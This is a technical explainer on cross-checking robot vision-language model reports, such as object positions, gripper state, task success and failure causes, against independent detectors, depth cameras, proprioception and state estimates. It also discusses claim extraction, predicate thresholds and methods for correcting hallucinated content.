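# Cross-checking robot language reports against independent perception and state estimation

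## Robot reports and the sensors that can check them

Cross-checking a robot's language reports means comparing what a robot's model writes about the world with evidence that the model did not produce. These models are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text. Engineers build them into robots so that the robots can take instructions in plain words, plan tasks and describe how the tasks went. A report is any statement the model makes about the scene, the robot's body, the outcome of an action or the cause of a failure. A report can be false even when it is fluent and shows no sign of doubt.

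Suppose a robot arm in a kitchen has spent a minute trying to put a mug on a tray, and its VLM then outputs this report:

"The red mug is on the tray, the drawer is closed and my gripper is empty. My first attempt failed because the mug was slippery. Nobody is near the arm."

The report contains several claims, each a statement that is true or false by itself. Some are about objects in front of the camera, one is about the robot's hand, one is about the past, and the last is about the absence of a person. If the control software accepts the report as true, the arm may start moving at once, and a person who believes it may go and wash the mug.

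### What the model does and what it reports

In many current robots, the VLM does not drive the motors. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes Google's July 2026 model as the high-level part of a robot's control. It talks with people, plans a task in steps and passes each movement to a vision-language-action model, a separate network that turns images and an instruction into motion. While the arm moves, the VLM processes the video and determines when the next step can begin, so the next movement can depend on its report that "the drawer is closed". *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) traces how Google's series changed from a model that reasons about scenes to one that directs action models.

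In the example, "The drawer is closed" is a scene description. "My gripper is empty" and "Nobody is near the arm" are statements of readiness, since other software may treat them as permission to move. "The red mug is on the tray" would usually be a scene description, but here it reports completion because placing the mug was the task. The simplest completion report is a single yes or no. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) calls this success detection, and gives the model images and a written instruction and asks for success or failure. Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, explain that the answer determines whether the robot repeats the attempt or goes on to the next stage of its plan.

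The sentence about the slippery mug is a failure explanation, an ability that makers now advertise too. Google DeepMind says on its *Gemini Robotics ER 2* product page that the model "can explain its thinking and actions". Test designers treat such abilities separately. For example, the ERIQ benchmark in *Unified Embodied VLM Reasoning with Robotic Action via Autoregressive Discretized Pre-training* (2025) has separate categories for scene understanding, success detection, task progress, and whether a mistake occurred and of what type.

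A VLM writes its answer piece by piece, giving each possible next word a probability based on the image and the words so far. It learned those probabilities from a large body of text and pictures, in which mugs often stand on trays and drawers in tidy kitchens are usually shut. When the mug is clearly visible, the image usually determines the wording. When the mug is small, half hidden or badly lit, the model may write what is typical instead of what the camera recorded, and the resulting sentence looks no different from a well-founded one. Graesser and Xu give an example in which the older version 1.5 of Google's model marked a wheelbarrow that was not in a picture of tools. Wheelbarrows are often found with garden tools, but one picture cannot prove that this expectation caused the error. Google warns in its developer documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER*, that the output may be incorrect,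 especially when the prompt is ambiguous or the input is unlike the training data.

Completion reports are biased toward success. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) compared thirteen VLM-based judges of robot attempts and found a tendency to declare success when the evidence was ambiguous, though they read the detailed reasoning of only one model. This bias produces false successes, which are failed attempts that the robot records or reports as successful. Judging how much of a task is complete is harder still. In Hansen and Xu's progress test, the model places each video frame in one of five bands of completion. By Google's own count, the 2026 model is right 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for picking a band at random.

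In the same documentation, Google lists text, images, video and audio as the VLM's inputs and text as its output, with no separate input for joint angles, depth or force. Unless a developer writes the gripper's reading into the prompt as text, the report "my gripper is empty" is based on how the gripper looks in an image, even though the robot's own sensors provide better evidence.

### The channels

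A channel is a source of evidence about the world and the processing that turns that evidence into a verdict. Most robot arms that use a VLM have some of the following channels, but few have all of them working well.

An object detector takes a camera image and returns boxes, each with a label and a score. Older detectors choose labels from a fixed list of classes. An open-vocabulary detector draws boxes around whatever objects a text phrase names, so a builder can pass it the words "red mug" straight from the report. The detector matches patterns in a flat image, so a mug box inside the tray box could mean that the mug is standing on the tray or that the gripper is holding it in the air between the tray and the camera. A missing box is also weak evidence, because the mug may be behind the kettle or its score may be just under the threshold. The detector often works on the same image as the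 VLM, so glare on the lens can cause errors in both.

A depth camera measures the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel. Given the camera's focal length and mounting position, software can turn those distances into points in space and compute whether the bottom of the mug is at the height of the tray or 10 cm above it. The points are unlabeled, so a detector or another program has to pick out the ones that belong to the mug. Glass, polished metal and very dark surfaces tend to produce gaps or wrong distances, and the camera can't measure anything behind the first surface. To check the claim that the drawer is closed, the software can compare the drawer front with the cabinet around it, but a gap of 3 mm may be smaller than the camera's error.

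Proprioception is a robot's measurement of its own body, such as its joint angles and the opening of its gripper, and it works in the dark. If the gripper's fingers have closed until they meet, there is no mug between them. If they stop 70 mm apart after a command to close, something is probably keeping them apart, or the mechanism has jammed. The width of the opening is not enough to tell a mug from a jar, and a sheet of paper hardly changes it.

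Some arms also have a force and torque sensor at the wrist, which measures pushes and twists on everything beyond it. After software subtracts the gripper's weight, a held 300 g mug adds about 3 N to the reading, but accelerating the arm adds forces that can hide so small a difference. Neither kind of measurement can reveal a mug that the robot is not touching or a person a metre away.

The state estimate is the robot's running calculation, from sensor data, of its own position and those of the objects around it. A typical program predicts each position from the previous estimate and the commanded movement, then corrects the prediction with new measurements. It can keep an estimate of the mug's position while the arm blocks the camera, and a well-built program also records how uncertain that estimate is. The program cannot recover what the sensors missed, and a camera calibration error shifts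 every object's estimated position at once.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, points out that a physics simulator gives an object's pose (its position and orientation) exactly, whereas perception on a real robot only estimates it. A true-or-false test of whether a mug rests on a tray is therefore exact in simulation and takes little computation. On hardware, an estimated gap of 4 mm between mug and tray, with an error of 10 mm either way, is too uncertain to show whether they touch.

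A scene graph stores objects as nodes and the relations between them as edges, such as "mug on tray" or "drawer part of cabinet". It is useful for objects that have left the camera's view. If the robot has turned towards the sink, for example, the graph still has an entry for the drawer. But the graph takes no measurements itself, so that entry may date from before somebody pulled the drawer open. An entry written by the VLM also cannot serve as evidence for the VLM's next sentence.

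### Support, contradiction and no verdict

A check compares one claim with evidence from a channel that did not produce the claim. For evidence *e* and claim *c*, the ratio P(*e* | *c*) / P(*e* | not *c*) measures how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio far above 1 supports the claim, a ratio far below 1 contradicts it, and a ratio near 1 or missing evidence gives no verdict. Few robots compute this ratio explicitly, and most apply a threshold to a distance or a score instead. The ratio is still a good way to judge whether a threshold makes sense.

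The report "my gripper is empty" is supported if the fingers close until they touch, and contradicted if they are stuck 70 mm apart. A camera that covers only the front half of the workspace can contradict "nobody is near the arm" by showing a person, but an empty picture gives no verdict because someone may be standing behind the arm. Software that records the empty picture as support lets the arm move without evidence that the area is clear. The robot may have no sensor that measures friction, in which case "the mug was slippery" should get no verdict, however plausible it sounds.

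Checks make errors of two kinds. A false acceptance occurs when a check lets a false claim through, and a false rejection when it stops a true one. The false acceptance rate is the number of false claims let through divided by the number of all false claims; the false rejection rate divides the true claims stopped by all true claims. Both depend on what the robot does when it gets no verdict, as an invented case shows. In 100 reports of an empty gripper, let 80 be true and 20 false, with these results:

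| Claim "my gripper is empty" | Support | Contradiction | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (80) | 70 | 4 | 6 |
| False (20) | 3 | 15 | 2 |

A robot that goes ahead unless a check contradicts the claim has a false acceptance rate of 5/20, or 25%, and a false rejection rate of 4/80, or 5%. With the same sensors and thresholds, a robot that goes ahead only if a check supports the claim has rates of 15% and 12.5%. Because the rates depend on how the robot treats missing verdicts, a published rate is incomplete without that rule.

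A single accuracy figure leaves out even more. On these 100 reports, a program that supports everything would be right 80% of the time and catch no false claims. Wan and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish false positives and false negatives separately, with the number of cases behind each. The two errors also have different consequences. An unnecessary second look at an empty gripper takes about a second, while accepting a false report can send a held object into the mug.

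### When a check runs

A check before an action tests the claims the action depends on. The robot needs an empty gripper to pick up the mug again, and it needs the space around its arm to be free of people before it moves at all. Hansen and Xu write that Google's model halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work only once the area is clear. If the check in such a system wrongly accepts "Nobody is near the arm", the robot restarts beside someone. According to Wan and colleagues, a gate that decides at run time whether an action may proceed has only milliseconds to do so, which favours a gripper reading or a simple distance test over a second large model.

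A check after an action tests whether the world changed as reported. By then the arm can move out of the camera's view, and the force record covers the whole attempt. Wan and colleagues cite a test in which leading multimodal models classified a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success, an error that measuring the drawer's position could have exposed. Navasardyan and colleagues note that robot builders also use such verdicts to rank control programs, select training data and reward learning robots, typically treating the verdicts as true. A monitor that runs during a long movement can check both the result of one part and the starting conditions for the next, because it tests each part before the next begins.

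The last chance to check a statement is before it reaches a person. Even if no movement depends on the sentence about the slippery mug, its reader may change the mug, the gripper's padding or the instructions because of it. This check can take several seconds, but it needs data recorded during the first attempt, because a new picture of the tray doesn't show how the grip failed. A claim about the present, such as "Nobody is near the arm", needs current data instead, because it may have passed a check before the movement and be false by the time someone reads it.

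### Earlier designs

In Inner Monologue (2022), a language model planned a robot's steps using feedback in words from success detectors, scene descriptions and people, which helped the robot complete more of its high-level instructions. The sensor results were input to the model, and the system was not designed to test the model's own account against them. REFLECT (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) gave a language model a summary of a robot's sensor record and asked it what had gone wrong. Woodpecker, also from 2023, used an object detector to correct sentences that a VLM had written about a picture. Wan and colleagues' survey includes several designs from 2025. AHA and RoboFAC are VLMs trained to recognise and explain failures, SAFE computes a failure score from the internal signals of the network that moves the arm, and Code-as-Monitor uses a model to write the checking program. Code-as-Monitor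 confirms that each program runs, but not that it tests what the task requires. By September 2026, the best of the thirteen judges in FailBench reached a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77, the average of its hit rates on successes and on failures, where guessing gives 0.5. All thirteen used only images and the instruction, although four of the fourteen data sources had also recorded force and torque or sound.

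## Splitting a report into claims and matching each to a sensor

Software has to divide a report into single claims before it can check any of them. A gripper reading can contradict "my gripper is empty", for example, but it can't test a whole paragraph that also mentions a mug, a drawer and a person. The software can let the VLM write freely and extract the claims afterwards, or it can make the VLM fill in a fixed structure with a field for each claim.

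Without this step, checks tend to be too lenient. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a text-checking system that repeatedly accepted statements with several parts because it had evidence for some of them. A robot would make the same error if it accepted the first sentence of the kitchen report because a detector had found a mug and a tray. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting helps when each part has its own matching evidence, but can make no difference or do harm when the evidence is coarse or the verdicts on the parts are unreliable. Splitting a report into ten claims is a poor use of effort if all ten are checked against the same camera image.

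### Extracting claims from free text

The extractor is usually a second language model told to list the claims in a text. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, judge extractors by three properties. Entailment means the claims must be true if the source text is true. Coverage means they contain all the checkable information and leave out the rest. Decontextualization means each claim keeps enough context for a checker to reach the same verdict as it would with the full text. For example, if the extractor separates "the mug was slippery" from "my first attempt", a checker might test the mug after somebody has dried it.

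Claimify first selects sentences with checkable content, then resolves ambiguous wording, and finally writes out the claims. Its developers compared it with three other extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. VeriScore had the highest share of claims that followed from the source, 99.2%, but it captured only 56.1% of the checkable pieces of information. DnD captured 92.2%, but only 89.1% of its claims followed from the source. Claimify captured 87.6%, and 99.0% of its claims followed from the source. A language model did most of this scoring, and the texts were answers to web searches, so the figures are only a rough guide to robot reports. Still, at Claimify's rate, about one checkable detail in eight would be lost before any check began.

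Claimify also discards a whole sentence if any part of it contains an ambiguity it cannot resolve. From "I put the mug back where it was and my gripper is empty", it could discard the claim about the gripper because "where it was" is unclear. That is reasonable for an encyclopedic answer, but a robot's software should keep the clear half and mark the other half as having no verdict.

A smaller test gave better results. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a fact-checker for answers to veterinary questions, compares 120 text segments by hand with the claims extracted from them and finds problems in 11. Five were slight changes of meaning, and none was an omission. Slight changes can matter on a robot, since "the drawer is closed" and "the robot closed the drawer" need different evidence.

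Some meaning is lost even when the extractor makes no mistake. "My first attempt failed" suggests that a later attempt worked without stating it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, warns that splitting a text can preserve its truth and still lose what it implies. It found no criterion in the literature it covered that would guarantee that splitting preserves even the truth.

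Other extractors are narrower by design. *Logical Closed Loop* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to extract only the objects from a picture description. The original VLM is then asked what each object looks like, and which objects in the picture look like that. If the second answer doesn't lead back to the same object, the object is probably invented. The method uses no outside sensor. On the kitchen report, its extraction step would keep the mug, the tray and the drawer but lose "on" and "closed". Woodpecker, which uses a detector, also begins by extracting the main objects.

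### Making the model fill in a structure

In *Leveraging Vision-Language Models for Open-Vocabulary Instance Segmentation and Tracking*, Pätzold, Nogga and Behnke (2025), working with real robots, instead have their VLM return a list in JSON, a text format with named fields that programs can read. Each visible object gets an entry with a name, a description of up to ten words and any other fields the developer wants. A program can then check directly whether an entry has a given field, without a second model to interpret prose. However, the software discards entries it cannot repair.

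The fields can also change the answers. When Pätzold and colleagues gave the VLMs the task "Find a pen" and added a yes-or-no field for whether each object was relevant, the models tended to label similar or barely visible objects as pens. Without that field, they described the same objects accurately. The researchers therefore asked about relevance in a separate prompt, after the description was complete. A "task succeeded" field next to the description of the mug might cause a similar bias, and it would be easy to try asking about success in a separate prompt too.

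A required field is riskier when the model has no evidence for it. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) gave thirteen language models social media posts with counts of likes and replies but no reply text, then asked how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 made up a reaction in one of 40 trials when it answered in prose, and in all 40 when it had to choose a value for a required "sentiment" field. When "insufficient evidence" was added as a value, GPT-5.5 made up no reactions, but the nine open-weight models still did so in 60% to 100% of trials. Fields with a fixed list of answers were worst, since a free-text field has room for a disclaimer.

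Usman's tests did not use images, but *Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations* (2026), which covers image input, cites a finding that forcing models to give structured output led them to generate objects that were not there. If the kitchen robot's camera cannot see the drawer and the only permitted values are "open" and "closed", the model cannot answer correctly. Each field needs a value such as "not visible", and the developer has to test whether the chosen model ever uses it.

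Default values can hide the same problem. Under the prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of structured answers about images, the model fills a required field it cannot read with the default value or, if there is none, the first value on the list. If a robot's developer copied that rule and listed "closed" first with no default, the robot would log an unseen drawer as closed. Correctly formatted output can also contain wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right.

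A fixed structure also excludes whatever its designer did not expect. If there is no field for spills, the model cannot report that the mug tipped over on the way. Fixed fields are still better for claims that a movement depends on, because software can block the movement when the gripper field is missing. Free text is useful for surprises and explanations, but it needs an extractor to pull out the claims. If a person reads prose while the software checks a separate JSON record, the prose remains unchecked, so it is safer to generate the prose from the fields after they have been checked.

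### The claims in the kitchen report

"The red mug is on the tray" contains at least five claims: there is a mug, there is only one red mug, the mug is red, it is over the tray, and it rests on the tray. The explanation that the attempt failed because the mug was slippery also has to be split, since the mug could have been slippery without causing the failure. The table below assigns each claim to a channel. Its distances are examples, and its last column is a judgement based on how the sensors work, since no published count was available.

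| Type | Claim | Channel that can test it | Measurement that would contradict it | Commonest reason for no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is a mug | Detector and depth camera | A clear view of the stated place with nothing standing there | Something blocks the view |
| Count | There is only one red mug | Detector, with depth to separate objects | Two red mugs 30 cm apart | Part of the workspace is out of view |
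| Attribute | The mug is red | Colour camera, within the mug's outline | Mostly blue pixels under white light | Glare or coloured light |
| Attribute | The drawer is closed | Depth camera | Drawer front 40 mm out from the cabinet | Gap smaller than the camera's error |
| Position | The mug is over the tray | Detector and depth camera | Centre of the mug 15 cm outside the tray's edge | Missing depth points on a shiny surface |
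| Contact | The mug rests on the tray | Depth camera and wrist force | Base of the mug 10 cm above the tray, or the gripper still carrying its weight | Gap smaller than the camera's error |
| Own body | My gripper is empty | Proprioception | Fingers stop 70 mm apart after a command to close | No command to close since the release |
| History | My first attempt failed | Stored images, gripper and force data | A recording of the released mug standing on the tray after that attempt | The robot kept no record |
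| Cause | The attempt failed because the mug was slippery | Gripper and force data from the attempt | The fingers never touched the mug | Several causes fit the same record |
| Absence | Nobody is near the arm | Cameras or scanners covering the whole area | A person 50 cm from the arm | Part of the area is out of view |

The gripper row shows that whether a sensor can test a claim depends on when it is read. After the robot releases the mug, its fingers are open, and the width reading is the same whether or not a mug is between them. The robot has to close its fingers before the reading can test the claim.

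Contact is a separate row from position because a single image can mislead about whether objects touch. *ESI-Bench* (2026), a simulated test for agents that can move around to get a better view, starts some questions from a viewpoint where two objects may appear to touch although they don't. Its separated objects are more than 5 cm apart, a much larger gap than the few millimetres between a tray and a mug that the gripper has not quite put down.

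### Turning words into predicates

A program can't test a claim that a mug is "on" a surface until someone defines "on" as a predicate, a condition that measurements can show to be true or false. The definition has to specify how large a gap between the mug and the surface is acceptable, how far the mug may hang over the edge, and whether the gripper may still be holding it.

Published definitions of "touching" and "on top of" vary widely. In REFLECT, Liu and colleagues count two objects as touching if the nearest points measured on them are less than 5 cm apart. If the mug and tray are touching, the mug is "on top of" the tray when over 70% of its points lie within the tray's outline as seen from above and over 70% are higher than the top of the tray. *Predicting Stable Configurations for Semantic Placement of Novel Objects* (2021) uses 5 cm as the limit for "near". It defines "touching"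 as a gap of at most 1 mm between the objects' exact shapes, or 2.5 mm between measured points. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), a set of simulated household tasks, requires vertical alignment and physical contact for "on top of".

Suppose the gripper is holding the mug 3 cm above a flat tray. By REFLECT's rule the mug is on top of the tray, but by BEHAVIOR-1K's rule it is not. REFLECT's rule can also reject a true claim. If a 10 cm mug stands on a tray with a 4 cm rim and its points are evenly spread over its height, only 60% of them are above the rim. That is too few for "on top of", and the mug also fails the test for "inside", which requires over half its points to be within the tray's shape.

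On hardware, the predicate also has to allow for measurement error. Let *g* be the measured gap between mug and tray, *e* the largest error the builder expects, and *t* the largest gap that still counts as "on". For this part of the definition, the check returns

- support if *g* + *e* ≤ *t*,
- contradiction if *g* − *e* > *t*,
- no verdict otherwise.

With *t* = 10 mm and *e* = 5 mm, a measured gap of 3 mm supports the claim, 8 mm is inconclusive, and 30 mm contradicts it. If the builder raises *t* to 50 mm, the same 30 mm measurement supports the claim.

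If success is poorly defined, a check can give the wrong result even with perfect measurements. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this in simulators that calculate every position exactly. One task asked the robot to place an object on a stand. The scoring program required the object to be within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and both grippers to have received a command to open, but it did not test height or contact. It recorded a success while the gripper was still holding a computer mouse 21 cm above the stand.

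Across 142 tasks in three benchmarks, researchers confirmed 61 defects in the programs that judge task success. Forty let unfinished work pass, and 21 rejected work that satisfied the instruction. The most common cause, in 17 cases, was a missing condition. Another 16 programs checked a stand-in for the physical state, such as the command to open the gripper, and 15 required something the instruction did not mention. One of these rejected a stapler lying on its mat because it was turned by 5°. The defects also affected the scores of published robot control programs. On a bell-pressing task, one control program's success rate fell from 95% to 20% once the researchers required the gripper to touch the bell.

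Their repairs suggest two conditions to complete the mug's definition. The gripper must no longer exert force on the mug, and all the conditions must hold for one second, which excludes a mug that is about to fall. Checking a completion claim also requires comparing the final state with the starting state. *Faster and Better?* (2026), another audit of robot benchmarks, lists a task that counted as successful before the robot moved, because the starting counter and the destination were the same.

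Song and colleagues begin their audit by writing down what the instruction requires, before describing what the code accepts. A robot builder can likewise start by writing down what the next action requires. If the robot is about to carry the tray, the mug has to stand securely on it. If someone only wants to know where the mug is, a gap of 5 cm makes no difference. For "near the arm", the right distance depends on how far the arm reaches and how quickly it stops. REFLECT's limit for "near" is 10 cm, which is sensible for two objects on a counter, but a hand 11 cm from a moving arm would not count as near.

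### Feeding a sensor to the model or holding it back

A builder can put a sensor's readings in the VLM's prompt, which should make the report more accurate, or keep them out and use them to test the report.

REFLECT is an early example of the first option. A detector labels the objects in each image, depth data place them in space, and rules turn their positions into relations such as "on top of". A sound model adds phrases such as "water runs in sink", and the gripper's state shows whether it is holding something. The program writes all this as timestamped lines of text. For each step of the plan, the language model GPT-4 reads the final state and answers whether the step succeeded. If the answer is no, GPT-4 reads the history up to that moment and writes an explanation. In one case, a robot reached the stove without its pot, and GPT-4 attributed this to a drop eight seconds earlier, when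 the text included "something drops".

On real recordings of failed actions, human evaluators accepted 68.8% of the explanations when the language model had sound data and 50.0% when it didn't. These percentages correspond to 16 recordings, so the difference is three cases. When Liu and colleagues had the model condense the sensor text first, evaluators accepted 37.5%. In a simulated example, the condensed version left out that the fridge was closed, which was why the robot had failed to pick up an egg.

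Once GPT-4 has read "something drops", the same line is weak evidence that its explanation is correct. The likelihood ratio from the previous section shows why. For a claim *c*, a sensor reading *e* and the model's report *r*, the combined evidence is

P(*r*, *e* | *c*) / P(*r*, *e* | not *c*) = [P(*e* | *c*) / P(*e* | not *c*)] × [P(*r* | *e*, *c*) / P(*r* | *e*, not *c*)].

The first factor is the evidence from the sensor, and the second is the evidence the report adds. If the model merely repeats the sensor reading, then for a given reading it writes the same report whether the claim is true or false. The second factor is then 1, so the report's agreement with the sensor adds no evidence beyond the reading itself.

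An invented example shows the effect on a robot whose gripper is empty in 100 cases and holds something in another 100. The finger sensor indicates "empty" in 90 of the empty cases and 10 of the others. Working from images alone, the VLM reports "empty" in 90 of the empty cases and 30 of the others, and its errors are independent of the sensor's. If the builder doesn't give the VLM the sensor reading, checking against the sensor catches 27 of the 30 false "empty" reports and passes the other 3, along with 81 of the 90 true ones. If the builder does give the VLM the reading and the VLM copies it, there are only 10 false reports, but all 10 pass, along with 90 true ones, because each report is checked against the reading it was copied from.

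Giving the model the sensor reading therefore improves its report but makes the check useless. In this example, withholding the reading blocks seven more false reports but also nine more true ones, which is worthwhile if a false report sends a held mug into the tray. A real model will fall somewhere between copying the reading and ignoring it. Developers face the same choice when deciding whether to include force data in a prompt.

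Information can also leak from the report into the check. Pätzold and colleagues have the detector search for each object using the VLM's description of it, so the detector's result is not fully independent of the report. Song and colleagues guard against a similar leak in their audit. The model that reviews a disputed success receives the instruction, the images and the verdict, but not the code that produced the verdict, so it cannot adopt the code's reasoning.

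Checking a report against the same data used to write it is still useful in some cases. A program can compare the finished text with the readings in the prompt to catch copying errors and omissions, such as the missing fridge door, but this doesn't show whether the readings were right. A fresh reading is a better check. If the robot closes its fingers again after the VLM has reported an empty gripper, random noise will probably differ from the first time, though a jammed finger will cause the same error twice.

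The builder can often get both an independent check and an explanation that uses the sensor readings by calling the VLM twice. In the first call, the VLM reports from the images alone, and the software stores that report and checks it against the gripper and force data. After the check, a second call gives the VLM the readings and asks it to write the explanation for the user. The second call may be too slow during a movement but is usually acceptable afterwards. The log should record which readings were in each prompt, because otherwise nobody can tell later whether a report that matches the readings was made independently or copied from them.

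## Checking objects and positions with detectors and depth

Researchers first paired detectors with language models to correct descriptions of photographs, so most published numbers on checking objects and positions come from photographs rather than robots. Those numbers still give a good idea of which claims a detector can settle.

### Woodpecker, stage by stage

*Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu et al., 2023) corrects a VLM's description in five stages without retraining the VLM. The kitchen report would go through these stages as follows.

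1. **Key concepts.** The language model GPT-3.5 lists the main objects as general categories in the singular, here "mug", "tray" and "drawer". The colour and the word "on" are not part of this list.
2. **Questions.** For each object there is a fixed question, whether the image contains any and how many. GPT-3.5 adds questions about attributes and places, such as what colour the mug is. Its prompt tells it to ask nothing about parts of the text that contain "maybe" or "likely", so a hedged sentence gets no such question.
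3. **Detection.** Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, answers the questions about existence and number. BLIP-2, an older VLM that gives short answers, handles the rest. A claim about position therefore depends on a second VLM looking at the same picture, and no measurement enters.
4. **Visual claims.** Software turns the answers into statements with box coordinates. If the detector returns no box for the mug, the statement is "There is no mug", even if the mug is behind the kettle.
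5. **Correction.** GPT-3.5 receives the report and the statements and rewrites the report with as few changes as possible. It puts the box coordinates after each object, so that a reader can look at the evidence.

The result is a new text, which a robot would have to split into claims again. A builder would do better to stop after the fourth stage and let a program change "There is no mug" to "no mug detected" and then compare the statements with the claims.

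Yin and colleagues tested the method on four VLMs from 2023. One test was POPE, which asks whether a named object is in a photograph. Each of its three settings had 300 questions, half of them about absent objects. The absent objects were chosen at random in one setting, from the dataset's most frequent objects in another ("popular"), and from objects that usually appear with those in the photograph in the third ("adversarial").

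When the absent objects were chosen at random, correction raised the accuracy of the model mPLUG-Owl from 62% to 86%. The published rates imply that it judged 71% of absent objects to be present before correction and 5% afterwards. But the share of present objects it recognised also fell, from 95% to 78%, and recognition fell in two of the other three models. The four models recognised between 35% and 95% of present objects before correction and between 77% and 79% afterwards. The detector's answers had probably largely replaced their own, so a report corrected in this way misses roughly the same objects as the detector.

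The second test, MME, has separate questions on number, colour and position. Its scores go up to 200, and a program that answers yes to every question gets 50.

| Model | Count, before → after | Colour, before → after | Position, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 95 → 160 | 78 → 155 | 53 → 55 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 62 → 163 | 65 → 122 | 53 → 60 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 73 → 132 | 67 → 145 | 58 → 78 |
| Otter | 95 → 160 | 118 → 165 | 50 → 52 |

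Position scores hardly improved in three of the four models. Yin and colleagues suspect that BLIP-2 is weak at spatial questions and that GPT-3.5 cannot work out spatial relations from box coordinates. If the second suspicion is right, GPT-3.5 already had the evidence in its prompt but failed to use it.

### Spatial relations from boxes

A few lines of code can work out the relation instead. *RelCheck* (Patil, Saxena and Andreopoulos, 2026) adds such a program to a Woodpecker-style pipeline. The program classes object A as left of object B if the centre of A's box is to the left of the centre of B's by more than 8% of the image width. If neither the horizontal nor the vertical offset is large enough, it outputs no relation. It outputs "on/inside" if one box lies within the other, with a tolerance of 5%. A separate network, RelTR, predicts relations such as "cat wearing hat" directly from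 the image. A newer language model, GPT-5.4, then uses all the evidence to rewrite the text.

The RelCheck paper tested its method on one VLM from 2023. On MME's position questions, the uncorrected model scored 50, the simpler Woodpecker-style pipeline 103 and RelCheck 135. RelCheck answered 45 of only 60 questions correctly, against 40 for the simpler pipeline. RelCheck's stronger language model does not explain this gain, because it scored 105 without the two kinds of relational evidence, box geometry and RelTR. Box geometry added about 17 points and RelTR another 13.

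RelCheck's net lead of five position questions comes from 13 that it got right and the simpler pipeline got wrong, and 8 where the reverse was true. In those 8, according to Patil and colleagues, the geometry program had found the correct relation, but the language model did not apply it because other evidence conflicted. A program that compared the relation in the claim with the one in the geometry, such as "left" with "right", would have flagged all eight. Language models are useful for turning sentences into claims, but there is little reason to let them overrule a comparison of two numbers.

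All the position questions were about left and right, which a flat image shows well, but it shows "on" badly. Seen from the side, a mug on a tray has a box that rises well above the tray's box, so the containment rule rejects the true claim that the mug is on the tray. Patil and colleagues tell the language model to ignore the box geometry for "in front of" and "behind", and also for "on" and "under" if nothing else contradicts the text. They propose adding a depth estimate next, but checking the kitchen report requires depth from the start.

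### Corrections that add errors

A model can make its own text worse by revising it. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*, had Qwen2.5-Omni-7B describe photographs, criticise each description using both the photograph and the text, and then revise it. The share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object rose slightly, from 7% to 8%, and a score for similarity to human captions fell from 0.588 to 0.528. With Woodpecker on the same model, 10% of descriptions mentioned an absent object.

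Their explanation is that the critic has already read the mistake. One of their photographs shows a wakeboarder holding a tow rope, with no boat in sight. In a free description, the model wrote that the rope was attached to a boat, but when it had to list single facts, it wrote that the rope led to something out of view. A critic that reads "boat" first may accept that claim when it checks the rope. In a test on 1,000 photographs that each lacked a typical companion object, ordinary feedback mentioned the missing object in 5% of cases, and Zhao and colleagues' method mentioned it in 2%. Their method lists facts from the image before any description exists, compares them with the description using a fixed formula, and repairs only the worst-scoring claims. The share of descriptions that included an absent object fell to 5%.

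This explains the naive critic better than it explains Woodpecker, whose evidence comes partly from a detector. Zhao and colleagues did not isolate what went wrong there. On the older LLaVA-1.5, Woodpecker improved both measures of AMBER, another test for invented content, so it does not always do harm. Correction may help a model that makes many mistakes and hurt one that makes few, because every rewrite can introduce a new error. Zhao and colleagues' own method also has a weakness when applied to robotics, because the same model lists the facts and writes the description. If it mistakes a jar for a mug, it may do so both times.

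*R-CoV* (Xie, Tonioni and colleagues, 2026) shows the same difference between old and new models. The method has the VLM draw a box around each object it has mentioned and describe that region seven times, then counts how often the descriptions mention the object. The descriptions are necessary because the VLM may return coordinates even for an object that isn't there. Averaged over POPE's three settings, accuracy rose by 34 percentage points for mPLUG-Owl but by less than 2 for the newer Qwen2.5-VL. Results from 2023 models are a poor guide to how much a check will help a current model.

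Rewriting is also too slow for some uses on a robot. On the hardware Zhao and colleagues used, a plain description took 38.5 seconds and Woodpecker took 246. A robot can correct stored reports overnight at that speed, but it can't wait four minutes before closing a gripper.

### Allowing only what the detector found

A builder can restrict the VLM to objects that a detector has already found, instead of correcting a free description. *Feedback-Enhanced Hallucination-Resistant Vision-Language Model for Real-Time Scene Understanding* (Alsulaimawi, 2025) does this with the detector YOLOv5 and the small VLM VILA. The software crops the image to each box that YOLOv5 draws, and VILA describes the object in it. If VILA mentions anything else, the software raises the detector's confidence threshold so that only more confident detections remain.

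The paper's abstract claims 37% fewer hallucinations, but in its results table the rate falls from 0.28 to 0.09, a 68% reduction. The paper does not explain the difference. A bigger problem is that it defines a hallucination as anything in the description that the detector did not find. If VILA correctly mentions a tray that YOLOv5 missed, the tray counts as an error. The software then raises the threshold, which may remove more real objects from the permitted list.

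Restricting the report to detected objects leaves out anything the detector cannot name. The standard version of YOLOv5 detects 80 classes, including "cup" but not "tray" or "drawer", so the kitchen report would include only a cup somewhere in the picture. Even for objects on the list, the detector's recall in this system was 0.66, so it missed about a third of them. An open-vocabulary detector has no fixed list, but it still misses objects. Omissions matter most for people. If the detector misses someone beside the arm, the report will not mention that person, and a reader may conclude that nobody is there.

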